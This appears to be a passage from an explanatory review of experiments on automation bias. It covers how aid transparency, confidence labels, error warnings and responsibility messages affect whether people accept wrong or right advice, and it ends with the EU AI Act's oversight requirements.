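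Showing the working helped students keep more of the right advice and decide faster, but they rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice. This may be because they could easily confirm a right answer by matching numbers, whereas finding a mistake often meant noticing that a symbol was missing from a graph. A display that listed every condition on the map and ticked those the aid had included could test this explanation.

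More information does not always help. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. In another study they cite, by Gegoff and colleagues, greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable. It did not help them do this when they knew the aid was highly reliable, perhaps because they did not examine the display closely enough.

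About half of the students in the vehicle experiment also saw labels describing the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90 or 60 percent confidence, and the labels were accurate. Yet these students accepted 89 percent of right advice and rejected 72 percent of wrong advice, almost the same as the 88 and 73 percent for students without the labels.

The confidence labels did affect the students' decisions. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students took 1.7 seconds longer over correct decisions and rejected 74 percent of its wrong advice, compared with 64 percent when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more of its right advice, and were not significantly better at telling right advice from wrong. When the aid was highly confident, students were right about 88 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every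 recommendation.

In an icing study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from case to case were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of the pilots who saw its confidence said they always rejected low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was right.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that transparency, in this case displaying an aid's confidence, did not significantly affect how often people followed its wrong advice. In one experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. An aid recommended turning left or right, and 75 percent of its recommendations were correct. Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. They followed 61 percent of the wrong recommendations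 and 76 percent of the right ones, compared with 51 and 75 percent for the other students. Both differences could be due to chance.

This does not contradict the vehicle experiment, because the ship display gave a confidence figure but no reasons. The figures were also misleading. The aid reported 75 to 80 percent confidence on the easiest problems, where it was never wrong, and 65 to 69 percent on the hardest, where it was wrong in 5 of 12 cases. Students who took these numbers literally would have had little reason to treat the two kinds of problem differently.

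Pharmer and colleagues had more success in another experiment, where they explained the aid's reasoning in advance. They told 72 students that the aid considered the rules of navigation as well as safety and efficiency. The students followed 72 percent of its right recommendations to turn and 68 percent of its wrong recommendations. In an earlier study, with an aid that did not consider those rules, the figures were about 66 and 85 percent. Both figures improved, but the aid had changed as well as the instructions, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations. The explanation may therefore account for little of the improvement.

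A plausible explanation for these results is that reasons help when they make checking easier. In the vehicle task, a low confidence label showed students that a recommendation deserved a closer look, but they still had to do the whole calculation. The aid's working divided that calculation into steps they could compare with the map. Under the earlier rule for when checking is worth the effort, the working reduces the effort of a check, whereas a confidence label only changes how likely the check is to find an error.

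*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that similarly concluded that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. The decision times in the vehicle experiment also fit this account, since students were faster when they saw the working and slower when they saw a low-confidence label. But easier checking should also have led them to reject more wrong advice, and it didn't. The account explains why students did better overall, but not why they still missed more than a quarter of the aid's mistakes.

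### Warnings and responsibility

Warnings and appeals to responsibility are meant to make people check advice more, but they don't make checking easier. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested both on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants' suitability, but for each job it overrated two applicants and underrated one.

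One group read only a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. The third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic description | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
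| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct applicants out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct applicants out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who read the warning opened nearly twice as many detail pages for the first job, but several other measures of checking showed no clear difference. They did not choose significantly better applicants, though they rated their decisions more highly than the group with the basic description did. A warning can apparently make people more satisfied with their decisions without improving those decisions.

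The tasks were easy, which left little room for improvement. Participants who checked more tended to choose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. Kupfer and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly remind users about possible errors. Their results support reminders as a way to encourage checking, but not yet as a way to improve decisions.

The responsibility message had no significant effect on either checking or choices, even though people who read it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. That explanation doesn't fit this experiment well, because the participants expected to explain their reasoning. They also suggest, more plausibly, that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so the message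 may have added little.

Earlier results on accountability are also mixed. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which people who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked more and made fewer errors. But in the study with the false fire warning, trying to make airline pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect.

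Whether people reject the right advice also depends on which decisions they have to defend. If a manager asks for an explanation only when someone has followed wrong advice, staff will have a reason to reject right advice too. RisCanvi creates the opposite incentive, because a second person must validate any change an official makes to its assessment. That may prevent careless changes, but it also makes a wrong assessment easier to confirm than to correct. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time. We can't tell from this figure alone whether they defer too much, since they may have good reasons to agree with most assessments.

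Kupfer and colleagues also propose planting errors in a system and pointing out the ones that users miss. This is promising, given how the life-support students responded to an early failure, but the planted errors would need to include both wrong advice and problems the system fails to report.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The evidence suggests awareness is useful but will not be enough. After a lesson on the errors that automation bias causes, the students in Skitka's study still followed 43 percent of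 the wrong directives, and they were no better than the others at noticing events the aid had failed to announce.
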